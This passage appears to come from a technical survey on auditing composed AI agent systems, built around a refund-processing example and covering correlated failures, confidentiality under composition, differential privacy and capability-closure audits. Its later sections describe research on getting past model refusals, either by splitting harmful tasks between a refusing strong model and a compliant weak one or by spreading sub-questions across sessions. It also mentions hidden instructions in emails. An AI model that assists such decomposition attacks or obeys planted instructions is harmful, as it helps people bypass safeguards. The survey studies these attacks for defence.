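While these studies observed existing models, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran an experiment that controlled how much two agents had in common. They gave pairs of agents 18,000 short tasks, or missions, from retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. The first agent passed its result to the second, and each had a contract with hard clauses. Ordinary code checked whether an agent had broken a hard clause, so no model's errors could affect the scoring.

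The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The second agent used the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and a model from Google in another 6,000. The researchers registered their hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the data.

When both agents used the same model, the first failed 39.4% of missions and the second failed 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed in 14.6% of missions, but both failed in 36.3%. Of the 2,418 missions in which at least one agent failed, both failed in 2,177 (90.0%).

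The table compares the three arrangements. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the agents failed independently. The last column is calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Second agent's model | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | Odds ratio | Share of the first agent's failures on which the second also fails |
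| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 90.0% | 784 | 92% |
| Different model, same vendor | 73.6% | 131 | 97% |
| Different model, different vendor | 79.4% | 107 | 87% |

Changing the model clearly weakened the association. Changing the vendor as well made no reliable further difference, because chance could explain the gap between the last two odds ratios. The researchers had predicted a steady decline across all three arrangements, and they report that this prediction failed. Since they tried only one substitute of each kind, the result is weak evidence about vendors in general.

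The last column, which is closest to what the shop needs to know, is less encouraging. The smaller model from the same vendor failed 97% of the missions that the first agent failed, more than a second copy of the first model did, because it was weaker and failed half of all missions. A different model helps as a reviewer only if it is also competent at the task.

The experiment's design limits what the shop can conclude. In a handoff, the second agent may fail because it received bad input, without sharing any weakness with the first. The experiment therefore also included arrangements in which the agents never saw each other's output, and changing the model weakened the association there too. The second agent was also doing its own part of the task, while Reviewer only approves or refuses. Its failure rate of nearly 40% is also far from Assessor's 2%. In a smaller run, a stronger model,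 Grok 4.5, went first and failed only 33 of 1,901 missions, but the second agent also failed on all 33.

### A guarantee from joint measurements

If multiplying the components' rates is wrong and the Fréchet bounds are too wide, the auditor can measure how often components succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues use these measurements to derive a certificate, which is a lower limit on the system's success rate that holds with a stated confidence. With m components there are 2ᵐ possible patterns of success and failure, or 16 for four components, each with an unknown probability.

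The method has three steps:

1. Run the components on the same missions and count how often each one succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together, and if possible each group of three.
2. Put a confidence interval around every one of these rates, making the intervals wide enough that they are all correct at once with 95% confidence.
3. Among all the ways of assigning probabilities to the 16 patterns that fit the intervals, find the one with the lowest probability that every component succeeds.

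The third step is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that a computer solves exactly. The certificate assumes that the missions are independent, but not that the components' failures are related in any particular way, because it uses the worst case consistent with the measurements.

In a test of the certificate on four copies of one model, all four succeeded in 53.3% of 717 missions. Based on the failure rates of single components and pairs, the certificate guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.6%. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this guarantee to 41.2% on the same data. Most of the remaining gap from the observed rate comes from the limited number of missions. If the measured rates were exact, including groups of three would place the success rate between 52.7% and 53.4%.

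It would take less data to fit a statistical model of the dependence, and engineers often do so. A common choice, the one-factor Gaussian model, attributes all correlation to one hidden influence, such as the difficulty of the mission. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how this can go wrong with three components that each succeed 60% of the time, where any two succeed together 46.5% of the time. The Gaussian model then implies that all three succeed 39.2% of the time. But the same rates are also consistent with this distribution:

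| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| All three succeed | 33.0% |
| Exactly one fails | 13.5% for each component, 40.4% in total |
| Exactly two fail | 0% |
| All three fail | 26.5% |

No amount of data on single components and pairs can distinguish the two cases. If the second is true, more data makes the fitted model's guarantee worse, because its margin of error shrinks around 39.2% when the true value is 33.0%. In simulations of this case, a nominal 95% lower confidence limit was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in 1% of trials with 2,000 missions.

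The shop has just two components in R3, so it only needs to count how often Reviewer approves Assessor's errors. If it has run the whole system, it can count wrong payments instead. The certificate becomes useful when the shop has tested overlapping parts of a longer chain but never the whole chain. The number of patterns doubles with each component, so a chain of 50 has too many to handle.

Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a second certificate for tests of the whole system, one that lets the auditor stop at any time. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that each claim will be handled correctly, at odds that would be fair if exactly 1 claim in 500 went wrong. With a moderate bet, every correct result multiplies the stake by 1.001 and every wrong payment multiplies it by 0.501. If each new claim has at least a 1 in 500 chance of going wrong, regardless of earlier results, the stake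 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor can therefore stop and declare that the system meets R3. At this size of bet, a clean record takes about 3,000 claims instead of 1,500, and each wrong payment adds about 690 more.

### Predicting shared failure from ordinary text

All of these measurements need tasks with known answers, which take staff time to produce. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models fail together from the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended questions, without any grading.

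Tieman and Markou's measure relies on file compression. A compression program saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They applied this to 38 models' answers to 100 prompts. They also repeated the calculation after scrambling the characters in each answer. This let them remove the similarity due only to length and character frequency, leaving the similarity in how the models arrange their text.

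Pairs of models that differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. The effect was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for the models' ability and for similarity in meaning. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

The shop could use the measure to shortlist candidates for Reviewer, but reducing missed errors by a tenth would not make R3 hold. If Reviewer misses 60% of Assessor's errors, a replacement that misses 54% would still let through 108 wrong payments in 10,000 claims.

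### A million steps without an error

Combining unreliable calls can work extremely well under the right conditions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues combined calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of making them all correctly.

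The researchers made a separate call for every move and put each move to a vote. They kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.999, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect million-move solution. Requiring a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes. With a lead of three, the system made every move correctly.

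Voting after every move matters. If a model errs on 1% of steps and each call covers 1,000 steps, only about one answer in 23,000 is entirely correct, so almost no votes are correct. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on the results of many steps at once helped only slightly.

The result also depended on the researchers supplying the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each step had to be small and have one right answer, which made it easy to tell when two votes agreed. The right answer also had to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. If p is 0.4 for some step, a vote with a lead of three picks the right answer only 23% of the time, so voting makes the system worse.

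Finally, the errors had to fall on different steps each time. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full task, some steps still proved much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. Doing so mainly reduced repeated errors. When they instead accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes on a step were both wrong much more often than they would be if errors were independent.

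Whether voting would help Assessor depends on where its 2% of errors come from. If it has a 2% chance of error on every claim, voting until one answer leads by three reduces the rate to less than 1 in 100,000. If it always gets the same 2% of claims wrong, voting changes nothing. The shop can find out which by sending the same claims to Assessor several times. Hidden text in an email would still be a problem even if Assessor's ordinary errors were random, because every vote would start from the same misleading form.

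Meyerson and colleagues also gave each call only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in a model's earlier work can make its later answers less accurate, which is a reason to keep that work out of its input. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived one at a time. They then rewrote the record of a model's previous answers to include a chosen share of errors. Accuracy on the hundredth word fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less susceptible.

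Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because training rewards these models more for succeeding at the task than for continuing the text plausibly. Removing the earlier answers from the input also helped the other models.

The effect does not lower the chance of a perfect run, since such a run has no errors in its record. It matters for R3 because R3 counts wrong payments across many claims. Suppose the shop shows Assessor its last 20 decisions to make refunds more consistent. One wrong refund could then raise the chance of error on the next 20 claims, and wrong payments would come in clusters. An auditor who starts every trial with an empty record would underestimate the error rate.

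## Confidentiality across connected components

R2 keeps other customers' records out of the reply. An auditor who searches each component's output for those records can miss a leak, because two outputs that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined.

Suppose the secret is another customer's refund of 40 euros. One component picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 713, and publishes it as a key. A second component adds the refund amount to the key, keeps the last three digits, and publishes the result, 753. Neither number alone reveals anything about the refund, because the key was chosen independently of it and every refund from 0 to 999 euros was equally likely to produce 753. Anyone who sees both numbers can subtract 713 from 753 and get 40.

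Testing the two outputs separately, however thoroughly, would not reveal this leak. The second component's secret is safe only while the key remains unpublished, and the first component publishes the key. In contract terms, the first component violates the second's assumption without violating any of its own guarantees.

### Noninterference

The standard definition of confidentiality is noninterference, which requires that what a low-privilege observer sees does not depend on secret input. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in 1982 for military computers that handle documents of several security levels. For a deterministic system, let x be a sequence of inputs, purge(x) the same sequence without the secret ones, and L the public output. Noninterference then means that for every x

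L(x) = L(purge(x))

The second component in the key example fails this test if the auditor treats the key as an ordinary input. With the key held at 713, raising the refund from 40 to 50 euros changes the output from 753 to 763.

The formula does not work for systems that behave partly at random, because the same inputs can give different outputs. Researchers therefore asked what an observer could deduce. In *A General Theory of Security Properties*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) imagine an observer who lists every run of the system that fits what they have seen. A confidentiality property requires this list to contain certain runs. Generalized noninterference, for example, requires that for any possible run and any change to its secret inputs, the system also has a run with the changed inputs and the same public events. Only the secret outputs may otherwise differ.

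The main worry at the time was the Trojan horse, a program that a trusted user runs and that secretly passes data to an accomplice. Such a program is written to exploit any effect of secret input on public output, however slight. A model that follows hidden instructions in a customer's email could do the same, so the auditor cannot dismiss a leak just because nobody would find it by accident.

### Secure systems that leak when connected

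McCullough showed in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a report that McCullough co-wrote, give an example with two systems that count messages:

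1. System A sends and receives secret messages, and may send extra ones whenever it likes. At some point it publicly announces "stop", followed by "odd" or "even", depending on how many secret messages it has sent and received so far.
2. On its own, A is secure. An observer who sees "odd" cannot tell whether A has received any secret messages, because A may have sent an extra one itself.
3. System B works the same way, except that it waits for someone else to say "stop". It is secure on its own for the same reason.
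4. An engineer now connects the two, so that A's secret messages and its "stop" go to B, and B's secret messages go to A. Both systems count every message that passes between them.
5. If A sends two messages and B sends one, both count three and announce "odd". If an outsider also sends A a secret message, A counts four and announces "even", while B still announces "odd".

If the two announcements differ, somebody outside must therefore have sent a secret message. Each system's own extra messages had served as cover, but once the systems are connected, an extra message changes both counts and no longer hides anything.

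This leak is small, though Brackin and colleagues warn that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one. McLean estimated how much information can leak in another of McCullough's examples. Two systems process secret requests. When a public user tells either system to cancel its work, it answers "nothing to cancel" half the time if it is idle and never if it is busy. McLean assumes that each system, on its own, works fast enough to always be idle when the command arrives. It therefore gives that answer half the time regardless of the secret requests it has processed, and leaks nothing.

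When the two systems are connected in a loop, each passes its finished requests to the other. A secret request then circulates indefinitely, and one of the systems is always busy with it.

| Who answers "nothing to cancel" | No secret request | A secret request is circulating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither system | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

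Neither system can leak information alone, but once they are connected, a Trojan horse can signal to an accomplice by either submitting a request or blocking all of them. It can send at most ½ × log₂(5/4), or about 0.16, bits per attempt this way (McLean's figure is about 0.17). At that rate, leaking a password of eight random letters would take at least about 230 attempts.

### One-way connections and loops

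Abadi and Lamport's composition theorem does not apply here, because it covers only properties of single runs. McLean therefore worked out separately which confidentiality properties survive which kinds of connection. All four properties in the table survive when two systems merely run side by side.

| Property | What it requires | Survives a one-way connection? | Survives feedback? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
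| Noninference | Deleting all secret events from a run leaves a possible run | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninference | For every run, there is one with the same public events and no secret inputs | Not in general | Not in general |
| Generalized noninterference | Any change to the secret inputs is compatible with the same public events | Yes | Not in general |
| Separability | Any secret history is compatible with any public history | Yes | Yes |

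McLean originally also listed generalized noninference as a property that a one-way connection preserves. Zakinthinos and Lee point out that this was a mistake. Hidden assumptions in the composition proofs had caused it, and McLean corrected it in *A general theory of composition for a class of “possibilistic” properties* (1996).

The last two columns differ because a loop places more constraints on the systems than a one-way connection does. In a one-way connection, the second system only has to accept whatever the first one sends. In a loop, the first system must also accept the second one's response, and so on for as long as they run. Each added constraint rules out some of the alternative runs that confidentiality depends on. In the counting example, if B's secret messages went to a third party instead of A, B could send an extra message that A would not count, so "odd" from one system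 and "even" from the other would prove nothing.

McCullough conjectured that noninterference composes as long as there is no feedback, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved it. *How and why feedback composition fails* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1996) proves that feedback is the only kind of connection that can break generalized noninterference in a system whose components all have it. It also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the whole system to have the property, so a designer can check a particular loop instead of banning all loops.

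By then there were many such results, each with its own notation and method of proof. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, re-proved several of them with a single lemma, which builds a run of the whole system by merging runs of its components. When a secret input changes, each component may have to adjust its hidden events to keep its public ones the same. Composition is fairly easy if these adjustments don't affect the other component, or if the effects run in only one direction. If they run in both directions, the components have to meet further conditions. Mantel also used the lemma to find a composable property weaker than one that an earlier paper had called the weakest of its kind, which is useful because weaker properties are easier to verify.

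Mantel also had a practical reason to want composition to work. Vendors often won't reveal how their products work, so the builder of a system may have no implementation to inspect. Mantel advises letting an unverified component handle confidential data or produce output that an adversary can see, but never both.

Programmers who verify their own code face a similar problem. Tools such as Jif and JSFlow check programs for leaks, but the condition they enforce lets a secret determine whether a program keeps making progress. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) shows that two programs can each meet this condition but fail it when they run in parallel and each regularly gets a turn. Suppose one program prints "1" if a secret number is even and otherwise stays silent forever, while another prints "0" forever. Both pass, because the condition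 does not count silence as a difference. When they run together, the output is a stream of zeros that contains a 1 only if the number is even, so the two possible outputs visibly differ and the combination fails. A stricter condition, which also forbids secrets from affecting progress, still holds when programs are combined this way.

### Leaks from a more specific component

Replacing a component with a more specific one, like connecting systems, can eliminate the runs that protect a secret. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that always outputs its secret bit.

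In the counting example, such a replacement can look harmless. Suppose an engineer removes system A's seemingly unnecessary secret messages. Every run of the new A is also a possible run of the old one, so the new A still meets any specification that describes permitted runs. But the removed messages had kept A secure. Without them, "odd" reveals that A has received an odd number of secret messages.

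The refund system could develop the same problem if the shop turns off randomness. Suppose Writer's input includes a confidential note about another customer that slightly affects the greeting. If the shop refused that customer's claim, Writer begins with "Dear" 51% of the time and "Hello" 49%, and otherwise the percentages are reversed. With randomness on, one greeting reveals at most about 0.0003 bits about whether the claim was refused. Some providers let customers turn randomness off so that the model always chooses the most probable token, and the shop might do this to treat equal claims alike, as R4 requires. Each greeting would then reveal whether the shop had refused the other customer's claim.

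McLean gives conditions under which a replacement is safe. Roughly, whenever the property requires combining two remaining runs into a third, the new component must still have that third run or a suitable substitute. The shop can't check this because it doesn't know which runs the provider has removed.

### Definitions strong enough to compose

One way to make confidentiality compose is to require more of each component. McCullough's solution was restrictiveness. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) calls this a "hookup property" because connecting restrictive components produces a restrictive system.

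Brackin and colleagues define it in terms of a component's internal states. Two states are equivalent if they differ only in secret information. A restrictive component has to meet three conditions:

- It accepts any input at any time, because refusing an input would itself be a signal.
- From equivalent states, equivalent inputs can lead to equivalent states.
- If it can produce some output from one state, it can produce an equivalent output from any equivalent state, and end up in an equivalent state again.

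A secret input therefore may not change the public part of the state at all. System B in the counting example breaks this rule. If a secret message arrives just before "stop", B's count changes and B has no time to send another message to hide the change. Restrictive components can't rely on hiding a change later, so connecting them in a loop doesn't break their security. When one sends an output, the other receives an equivalent input whatever the secret is, and the receiver's state remains equivalent.

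Separability also composes, but it is more restrictive. It requires every possible secret history to be compatible with every possible public history. A system that keeps a confidential log of public events violates this requirement even though no secret leaks, because the log depends on what public users do. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* calls it "unrealistic to expect systems to be separable in practice". Zakinthinos and Lee proposed an alternative that lets public events influence secret ones, and proved that it composes.

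Cryptographers went further with universal composability, which Canetti introduced in 2001. They describe an ideal version of a task, in which a fully trusted party receives everyone's inputs and hands out the results. A protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, there is an attack on the ideal version that looks the same to any outside observer. This observer chooses the inputs, sees the outputs, and can exchange messages with the attacker throughout. Because the observer can stand for any other program running alongside the protocol, the composition theorem allows engineers to replace the ideal party with the real protocol inside any larger system, including one with loops.

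This guarantee is also hard to achieve. Canetti and Fischlin proved in 2001 that two parties cannot even perform a sealed-bid commitment to this standard without some trusted setup, such as a random string that both accept. Proofs of universal composability also need the full text of the protocol. Cryptographers have that text for the encrypted connection between the shop and a provider, but nobody outside the provider has anything comparable for Assessor. Restrictiveness has the same drawback because it refers to internal states that the shop cannot see.

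### Accounting for a limited loss

The definitions from noninference to restrictiveness also ignore how often each output occurs, which matters especially for language models. A model that samples its tokens at random usually gives every token a nonzero probability, so almost any reply is possible whatever the secret is. Suppose Writer reveals another customer's refund in 99.9% of its replies and otherwise writes something at random. An observer can never rule out any refund with certainty, so Writer may satisfy such a definition despite these leaks.

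Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, uses probabilities instead. It accepts that some information will get out and sets a limit on how much. Let M be a random procedure that computes something from a set of records. In the form now common, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set E of possible outputs,

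P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

When δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about any individual.

Suppose the shop wants to tell Assessor how many refunds it paid last month for chipped kettles. If each customer has at most one claim, one customer's record changes this count by at most 1. The shop can achieve an ε of 0.1 by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10, which shifts the count up or down by 10 on average. An error of that size is tolerable for a count of 2,000 but makes a count of 12 useless.

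The losses from several releases add up in a known way. Under basic composition, k releases that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (kε, kδ)-differentially private, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved a tighter rule in 2010, known as advanced composition. For any δ′ above 0, the releases together are (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, where

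ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

Suppose the shop releases 100 such counts, each with an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0. Basic composition gives a total ε of 10, which allows one record to change a probability by a factor of about 22,000. With δ′ at 1 in 100,000, advanced composition gives 4.80 + 1.05 = 5.85, a factor of about 350. This protection is much better but still weak. For 10 counts, basic composition gives 1 and advanced composition gives 1.62, so the shop should use the basic rule. The advanced rule gives a lower total only when there are at least 29 counts.

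This approach suits opaque components because no later use of the noisy counts can increase the privacy loss. Assessor and Reviewer can exchange messages about the counts indefinitely, and the limit still holds regardless of how either model works. The only conditions are that the shop's own code adds the noise and that the models have no other access to the records.

Random token sampling does not provide this protection by itself. If Assessor reads the raw records, its answers vary, but nobody has calibrated that variation to the influence of a single record, so the shop can't calculate a useful figure for the privacy loss. Differential privacy also doesn't satisfy R2 as written, because R2 permits no disclosure and the noisy counts reveal a little. The shop would have to replace R2 with a numerical limit.

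### The refund chain with and without a loop

For R2, the secret is everyone else's records and the observer is the customer who reads the reply. The original refund system has only one-way connections:

email → Reader → Assessor → Reviewer → payment code → Writer → reply

If the shop's database code gives Assessor only the record of the customer who made the claim, no secret enters this chain. R2 then holds regardless of what the four models do, as long as the providers carry nothing over from other customers' claims through notes, stored text or training. Trials can reveal some violations of this condition but cannot prove there are none.

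Now suppose the shop also shows Assessor some past claims, so that it can write a confidential note for Reviewer about how staff handled similar cases. The customer will learn the amount and the verdict, but must not learn anything about the past claims. For a given form, let s be the past claims, n the note, a the amount and v the verdict. The auditor can still derive R2 from two premises:

- The probability of each amount is the same whatever s is.
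- Once the amount is known, the probability of each verdict is the same whatever n is.

If Reviewer draws its tokens independently of Assessor, then

P(a, v | s) = Σₙ P(a, n | s) × P(v | a, n) = P(a) × P(v | a)

The joint distribution of the amount and verdict does not depend on the past claims, so the customer learns nothing about those claims from seeing both. If Writer receives nothing else that depends on the past claims, the reply does not depend on them either. The two draws must be independent because shared randomness could act like the key that revealed the 40-euro refund.

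The shop then decides that Reviewer may send questions about the note back to Assessor, and that the two models may continue until Reviewer is satisfied:

email → Reader → Assessor ⇄ Reviewer → payment code → Writer → reply

The auditor can no longer infer R2 from the same premises. Those premises describe an Assessor that answers once, but its final amount may now depend on Reviewer's questions, which depend on the note, which depends on the past claims. The models may also behave like the two counting systems, so that the amount and verdict together reveal information that neither reveals alone. The length of the discussion may also leak information, because a customer who waits longer than usual for a reply may guess that the past claims were contentious. The loop may not leak, but the auditor needs new evidence to infer R2.

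The auditor could recover the derivation by demanding more of each turn. Suppose the shop makes a fresh call for every turn, sends the model the whole exchange so far, and always allows exactly two rounds. The loop then unrolls into a longer one-way chain:

Assessor → Reviewer → Assessor → Reviewer

If the public part of every answer depends only on the earlier public parts, the probabilities multiply as before, with one factor per turn. But the auditor would have to know that this condition holds for every possible exchange of notes and questions, which is far more than the auditor needed to know about a single form.

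It is also unlikely to be exactly true. A language model calculates the probability of each token from all the text it has received, so a confidential note will usually shift the probabilities of the amounts at least slightly. Paired trials that change only the past claims can detect large shifts but cannot rule out small ones. The shop can avoid the problem by following Mantel's advice and using two separate calls. One proposes the amount without seeing any past claims, and the other reads the past claims and writes notes that go only to staff.

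## Harmful or unfair results from acceptable steps

The two separate calls protect other customers because a disclosure requires both access to the past claims and influence over the reply, and neither call has both. Many other harms also require several conditions together. An auditor who checks components one at a time can miss such a harm because each component passes.

### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

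*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by its capabilities, the things its components can do, such as searching a database or sending an email. A rule (S, T) means that a system with every capability in the set S also gains those in the set T. If any member of S is missing, the rule has no effect. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is the set of all capabilities the system can reach by starting with A and applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing from F, a list of forbidden capabilities.

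Suppose the shop lets Assessor read any customer's record, so that it can compare similar claims. It also lets Writer send mail to any outside address, because some customers want the reply to go to a relative. Call these capabilities r and m, and let d be the disclosure of one customer's record to somebody else. The only rule is ({r, m}, {d}), and d is forbidden. Then:

- cl({r}) = {r}
- cl({m}) = {m}
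- cl({r, m}) = {r, m, d}

Alone, Assessor is safe because it cannot reach an outsider, and Writer is safe because it has no records to send. A system that contains both can disclose a record. Spera's entire proof that two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one is the same example, with three capabilities and one rule. One example is enough because Spera needs to show only that this can happen.

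The example needs a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one condition, anything reachable from r and m together would be reachable from r or m alone, so safe components would always make a safe system. Checking components separately therefore works for harms that need only one capability.

In Spera's model, if the whole system is safe, so is each part, because removing capabilities never makes a new one reachable. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves the same one-way implication for "skills", the add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. But both results assume that components only add abilities. The shop's payment code removes one by blocking large transfers that staff have not approved. A model that would be dangerous with direct access to the bank account can therefore be part of a system that meets R1.

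Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Logicians and computer scientists already knew that combining safe sets can produce an unsafe one, and security researchers have studied attackers who combine harmless permissions for decades. Spera mainly adds a method of auditing AI agents. Given the rules, a program can compute a closure in time proportional to the size of the rule list, so the shop could check each new tool before connecting it.

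Spera also states that deciding whether a given set is a smallest unsafe combination is computationally hard (coNP-complete). This appears to be a mistake. A program can check this quickly by computing the closure of the set, then computing it again with each capability left out in turn. Listing every such combination can take very long, because there may be exponentially many.

The shop's main obstacle is getting the rules, because the audit needs a complete list and opaque components do not come with one. An A2A Agent Card lists an agent's skills but not what those skills make possible in combination with another company's agent. If a rule is missing, the audit wrongly reports an unsafe combination as safe. Spera leaves for future research how to learn rules reliably from records of past runs.

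### How common such combinations are

Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, in which AI agents used several tools, to see whether rules with several conditions occur in practice. In 42.6% of the runs, at least one step depended on several capabilities together. The share was 47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other.

Most of these dependencies are harmless. In Spera's example of a trip to Paris, an agent can book a flight only after it has both a price and a visa check. The figure therefore shows that the kind of rule the theorem requires is common, but it doesn't measure how often such rules lead to harm. An automatic procedure identified the dependencies in the first benchmark, and two people who labeled a tenth of those runs by hand largely agreed with each other. Spera had planned a replication on two more collections but had no results yet.

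Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, came closer to measuring the harmful cases. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and labeled each one with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. They then listed ten forbidden combinations of capabilities and found that 651 of the skills contained none of them. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills, 22.25% did contain one. In 72% of the flagged pairs, one skill could read files and the other could send data out, much like Assessor and Writer.

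Most of the alarms were false. A person reviewed 200 flagged cases after two language models had assessed them, and the results imply that about 18% of all flagged cases are real risks. For the combination of reading files and sending data, only 2 of the 20 reviewed cases were real. This is partly because the labels came from searching the skills' text and code for telltale patterns. A rule can also be too coarse even when the labels are right. For example, the original refund system also reads records and sends mail, but Assessor reads only the claiming customer's record.

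A dangerous combination of skills also does nothing until a model uses it. Wang and colleagues directly asked several models to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands in all nine trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. In a separate test, six models from other companies complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a dangerous pair installed. The skills determined what the models could do, but the dangerous pair did not make them more willing to comply.

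### Misusing several safe models

Nobody in the refund example intends harm, but someone who does can combine acceptable steps to cause it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed in experiments that this works with AI models that are individually safe.

Researchers paired a highly capable frontier model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that complied but often lacked the skill to carry them out. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. The frontier model did the difficult part and the weaker model did the rest. Nobody had to trick the frontier model, and it never produced anything harmful.

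The researchers tried this on four types of task. The table gives one pair of models for each of three types.

| Task | Success rate of the better model alone | Success rate of the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | 3% | 43% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | 2% | 30% |
| Scripts for breaking into computers | 11% | 22% |

The fourth task was to write messages that would turn simulated people against a politician, and the pair again did better than either model alone. For comparison, the researchers split tasks into parts and gave every part to the same model. This helped much less than using two models, so the gain came mostly from combining models with different strengths.

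The gain varied a good deal. On the flawed code, the small model Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with help, while the larger Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. GPT-4 judged the code and the scripts, and a language model wrote the tasks, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the largest differences. The models are also long out of date. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose with the ability of both models in a combination, and they expected the problem to grow.

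Later studies found that an attacker can do much the same with a single strong model by spreading the work over separate conversations. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* with 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly. When a weak model broke each question into innocent-looking ones and combined the answers, the success rate was 45% to 51%, depending on the version of the method. The 1% reflects refusals, and random guessing would score higher, so the real gain is smaller than these figures suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, got 65% right when asked directly and about 80% when the questions were split.

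Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models the subtasks of two harmful projects, one involving a physical weapon and the other email fraud, and changed only how they delivered the subtasks. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the subtasks were in one request, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the subtasks became more spread out. Two of the nine models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no meaningful increase in success.

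### Harm as accumulated information

These attacks succeed although no single answer is forbidden. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure harm by how much closer a series of answers brings someone to forbidden knowledge. If p is the attacker's confidence in the correct forbidden answer before the exchange and p′ the confidence afterwards, the leakage is

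p′ × log₂(p′ / p)

An attacker whose confidence in the correct answer rises from 10% to 90% has gained about 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.03 bits because the attacker still hardly knows the answer. Becoming more confident in a wrong answer does not count as leakage.

Suppose a provider can ensure that the expected leakage from any single answer is at most ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected leakage from k answers is then at most

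k × ε + (a term for the dependence between the answers)

The first part resembles the basic composition rule of differential privacy. The second part is zero if the answers are independent once the forbidden fact is fixed, but it can also account for the entire leak. In the earlier example of the random key, ε was zero for each published number, but the two together revealed the refund exactly.

Even without dependence, enforcing the limit can withhold most answers from honest users. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple mechanism that returns the model's real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise. Suppose a single real answer could leak up to 1 bit, and the provider wants to allow at most 1 bit over 100 answers. Each answer may then leak only 0.01 bits on average, so t has to be 0.01, and honest users also get an average of 99 blanks for every 100 questions that the mechanism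 covers. A more selective mechanism could do better, but the researchers also prove that under any such mechanism, users whose questions are close to the forbidden subject can learn only a little more than the attacker is allowed to learn.

The provider would also have to know k. Someone who can open a new account whenever the old one reaches its limit can ask as many questions as they like.

### What a single provider can see

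*The AI Safety Paradox*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, compares a model call to a bank teller who follows every rule while carrying out one step of a fraud and cannot see the other steps. Banks deal with this through transaction limits and bank-wide alarms rather than relying on tellers to be more virtuous.

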